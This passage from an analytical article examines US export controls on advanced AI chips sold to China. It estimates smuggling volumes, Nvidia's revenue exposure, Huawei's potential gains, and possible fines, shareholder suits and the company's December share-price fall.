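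Both companies could also lose legal sales to China. In January 2026 the US government replaced its general policy of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. Applicants must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have an American third party test the chips and guard against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

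American companies have won approval to sell about 880,000 chips to China under this policy, including H200s and AMD's MI325X, the Associated Press reports. At $31,000 each, the price per chip estimated from Megaspeed's server order, they would be worth about $27 billion, more than three times the total alleged for Alice Huang's network. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November. Nvidia leaves Chinese data-centre sales out of its quarterly forecast, so losing the approvals would reduce its potential revenue more than the revenue it expects.

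Lawmakers have some reason to attack these approvals, because the Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military. Meeks also says Huang testified that the administration solicited a donation from Nvidia for the White House ballroom, and that Nvidia gave it shortly before the government allowed H200 sales. The timing alone does not show that the donation led to the decision, but Democrats in the new Congress will probably pursue the matter.

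### What Grunewald's estimate implies for sales

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. Smuggled sales go unreported, so analysts have to estimate the total from import records, court cases, company filings and press reports, then compare it with legal imports and Chinese-made chips. An error in any of these changes the percentage. Undercounting Chinese-made chips, for example, makes the smuggled and rented share look too large.

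Grunewald checks some cases against physical limits. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China, in which a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth. Grunewald points out that these servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. At $245,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 10,200 servers, and an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the total is 102 megawatts. It seems unlikely that one little-known company had so much of the country's capacity, which makes it more likely that the servers went elsewhere.

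The "almost half" estimate covers chips that China's AI companies can use now, which they acquired over several years. Nvidia already has the money for those chips, so only future purchases are at risk. The estimate therefore does not mean that Nvidia would lose half its Chinese business, let alone half its total sales.

The table gives a rough idea of their size by spreading the alleged totals over three years and comparing them with $463 billion, four times Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue.

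| Trade that the controls stop | Purchases per year | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang's alleged network only | $2.5 billion | 0.5% |
| The network, all of Megaspeed's imports and OBON | $4.9 billion | 1.1% |
| Five times the row above | $24 billion | 5% |

The second row counts some chips twice, because Megaspeed is reportedly part of the network. The third row is an invented allowance for buyers nobody has identified. All three rows include money that went to server makers, so Nvidia's own loss would be smaller.

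Even 5% would be a substantial loss, but while chips are in short supply Nvidia can sell them to other buyers, so the rule would mostly change who gets them. Neoclouds in South-East Asia with mostly Chinese customers would lose more, because they can't easily move their buildings or the debts attached to them.

If supply caught up with demand in 2027 or 2028, these buyers would matter more to Nvidia. It might then have unsold stock, and they have been willing to pay for older chips through several layers of middlemen.

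### Whether Huawei would gain

Jensen Huang has long argued that export controls help Chinese chipmakers. On a 2025 earnings call, he said that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthened them abroad.

Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, is the obvious beneficiary. A Chinese AI company that loses access to chips it rents in Malaysia cannot legally replace them with AMD's best accelerators, so a domestic chip is one of its few options. To move to Ascend, the company must adapt software written for CUDA, and after doing so it has less reason to return to Nvidia if the rules change.

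The smuggling is evidence that Huawei could not meet Chinese demand. Chinese companies would have had little reason to pay middlemen for banned chips, or to rent them abroad, if they could have bought enough good ones at home.

Manufacturing is the main limit on Huawei's output. US rules prevent TSMC from making Huawei's chips, so Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, so it has to print those circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and tends to produce more defective chips. Huawei also needs stacks of fast memory, which the United States also restricts from export to China.

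The November rule makes this harder for other Chinese designers. It narrows the ways a foundry or packaging company can show that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is not a restricted AI chip. Some Chinese designers may therefore have to move work to SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for capacity.

Under stricter export controls, Huawei would probably be able to raise prices before it could sell many more chips. In the short run, the controls would mostly leave Chinese AI companies with less computing power. Over several years, guaranteed demand would give Huawei and SMIC more money and more reason to expand, and Nvidia and AMD might find the Chinese market much harder to re-enter.

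### Fines, shareholder suits and the December share price

Fines for breaking export controls have been well below the $15 billion that Nvidia could in theory face. The law's alternative limit, $374,474 per violation according to the Compute Law Blog, matters mainly for small shipments. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without licences, or 27% of their value. At that rate, $7.5 billion of sales would mean a fine of about $2 billion, roughly 3% of Nvidia's net income in its latest quarter.

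Nvidia could face higher costs if the government also pursued past remote access. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier remote access arrangements. Companies that relied on the common view that renting was legal would have a good argument against penalties.

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, shows why a trade ban would be far worse than a fine. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement, and within weeks the company had suspended its main operations. It agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to get the ban lifted. A ban on exports by Nvidia would also disrupt American AI companies, because suppliers make and assemble so much of Nvidia's equipment abroad. Such a ban is very unlikely under a president who called Huang's return vital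 to the US economy.

Shareholders could also seek damages over Nvidia's past denials. They would have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, and that the shares fell when the truth came out. *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (CBS News, 2026) contrasts Huang's testimony with his earlier remarks, but this would help prove the first point only if he had reason to doubt those remarks when he made them. The second point is hard to prove because so much other news moved the shares. A fall caused by Huang's affair or by the election would not count as damage from a false statement about chips.

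Investors in Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, recovered about $7.2 billion, the largest total from an American shareholder class action. Nvidia could pay that amount without borrowing, since it equals about 11% of the company's latest quarterly net income.

Nvidia fell 7.8% on 4 December, when it missed the deadline for its quarterly report and disclosed the review of shipments in Taiwan. At the 24 November price of about $155, a fall of that size is worth about $290 billion, or 19 times the $15 billion ceiling on fines. Scott had agreed the day before to add the chip bills to the defence bill, but this is unlikely to explain so large a fall, because the most important of them bans sales that Nvidia cannot make anyway. Doubts about the company's controls and accounts are a more plausible cause. Because these problems are specific to Nvidia, they could send investors or customers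 to AMD, which a ban on both companies' chips would not do.
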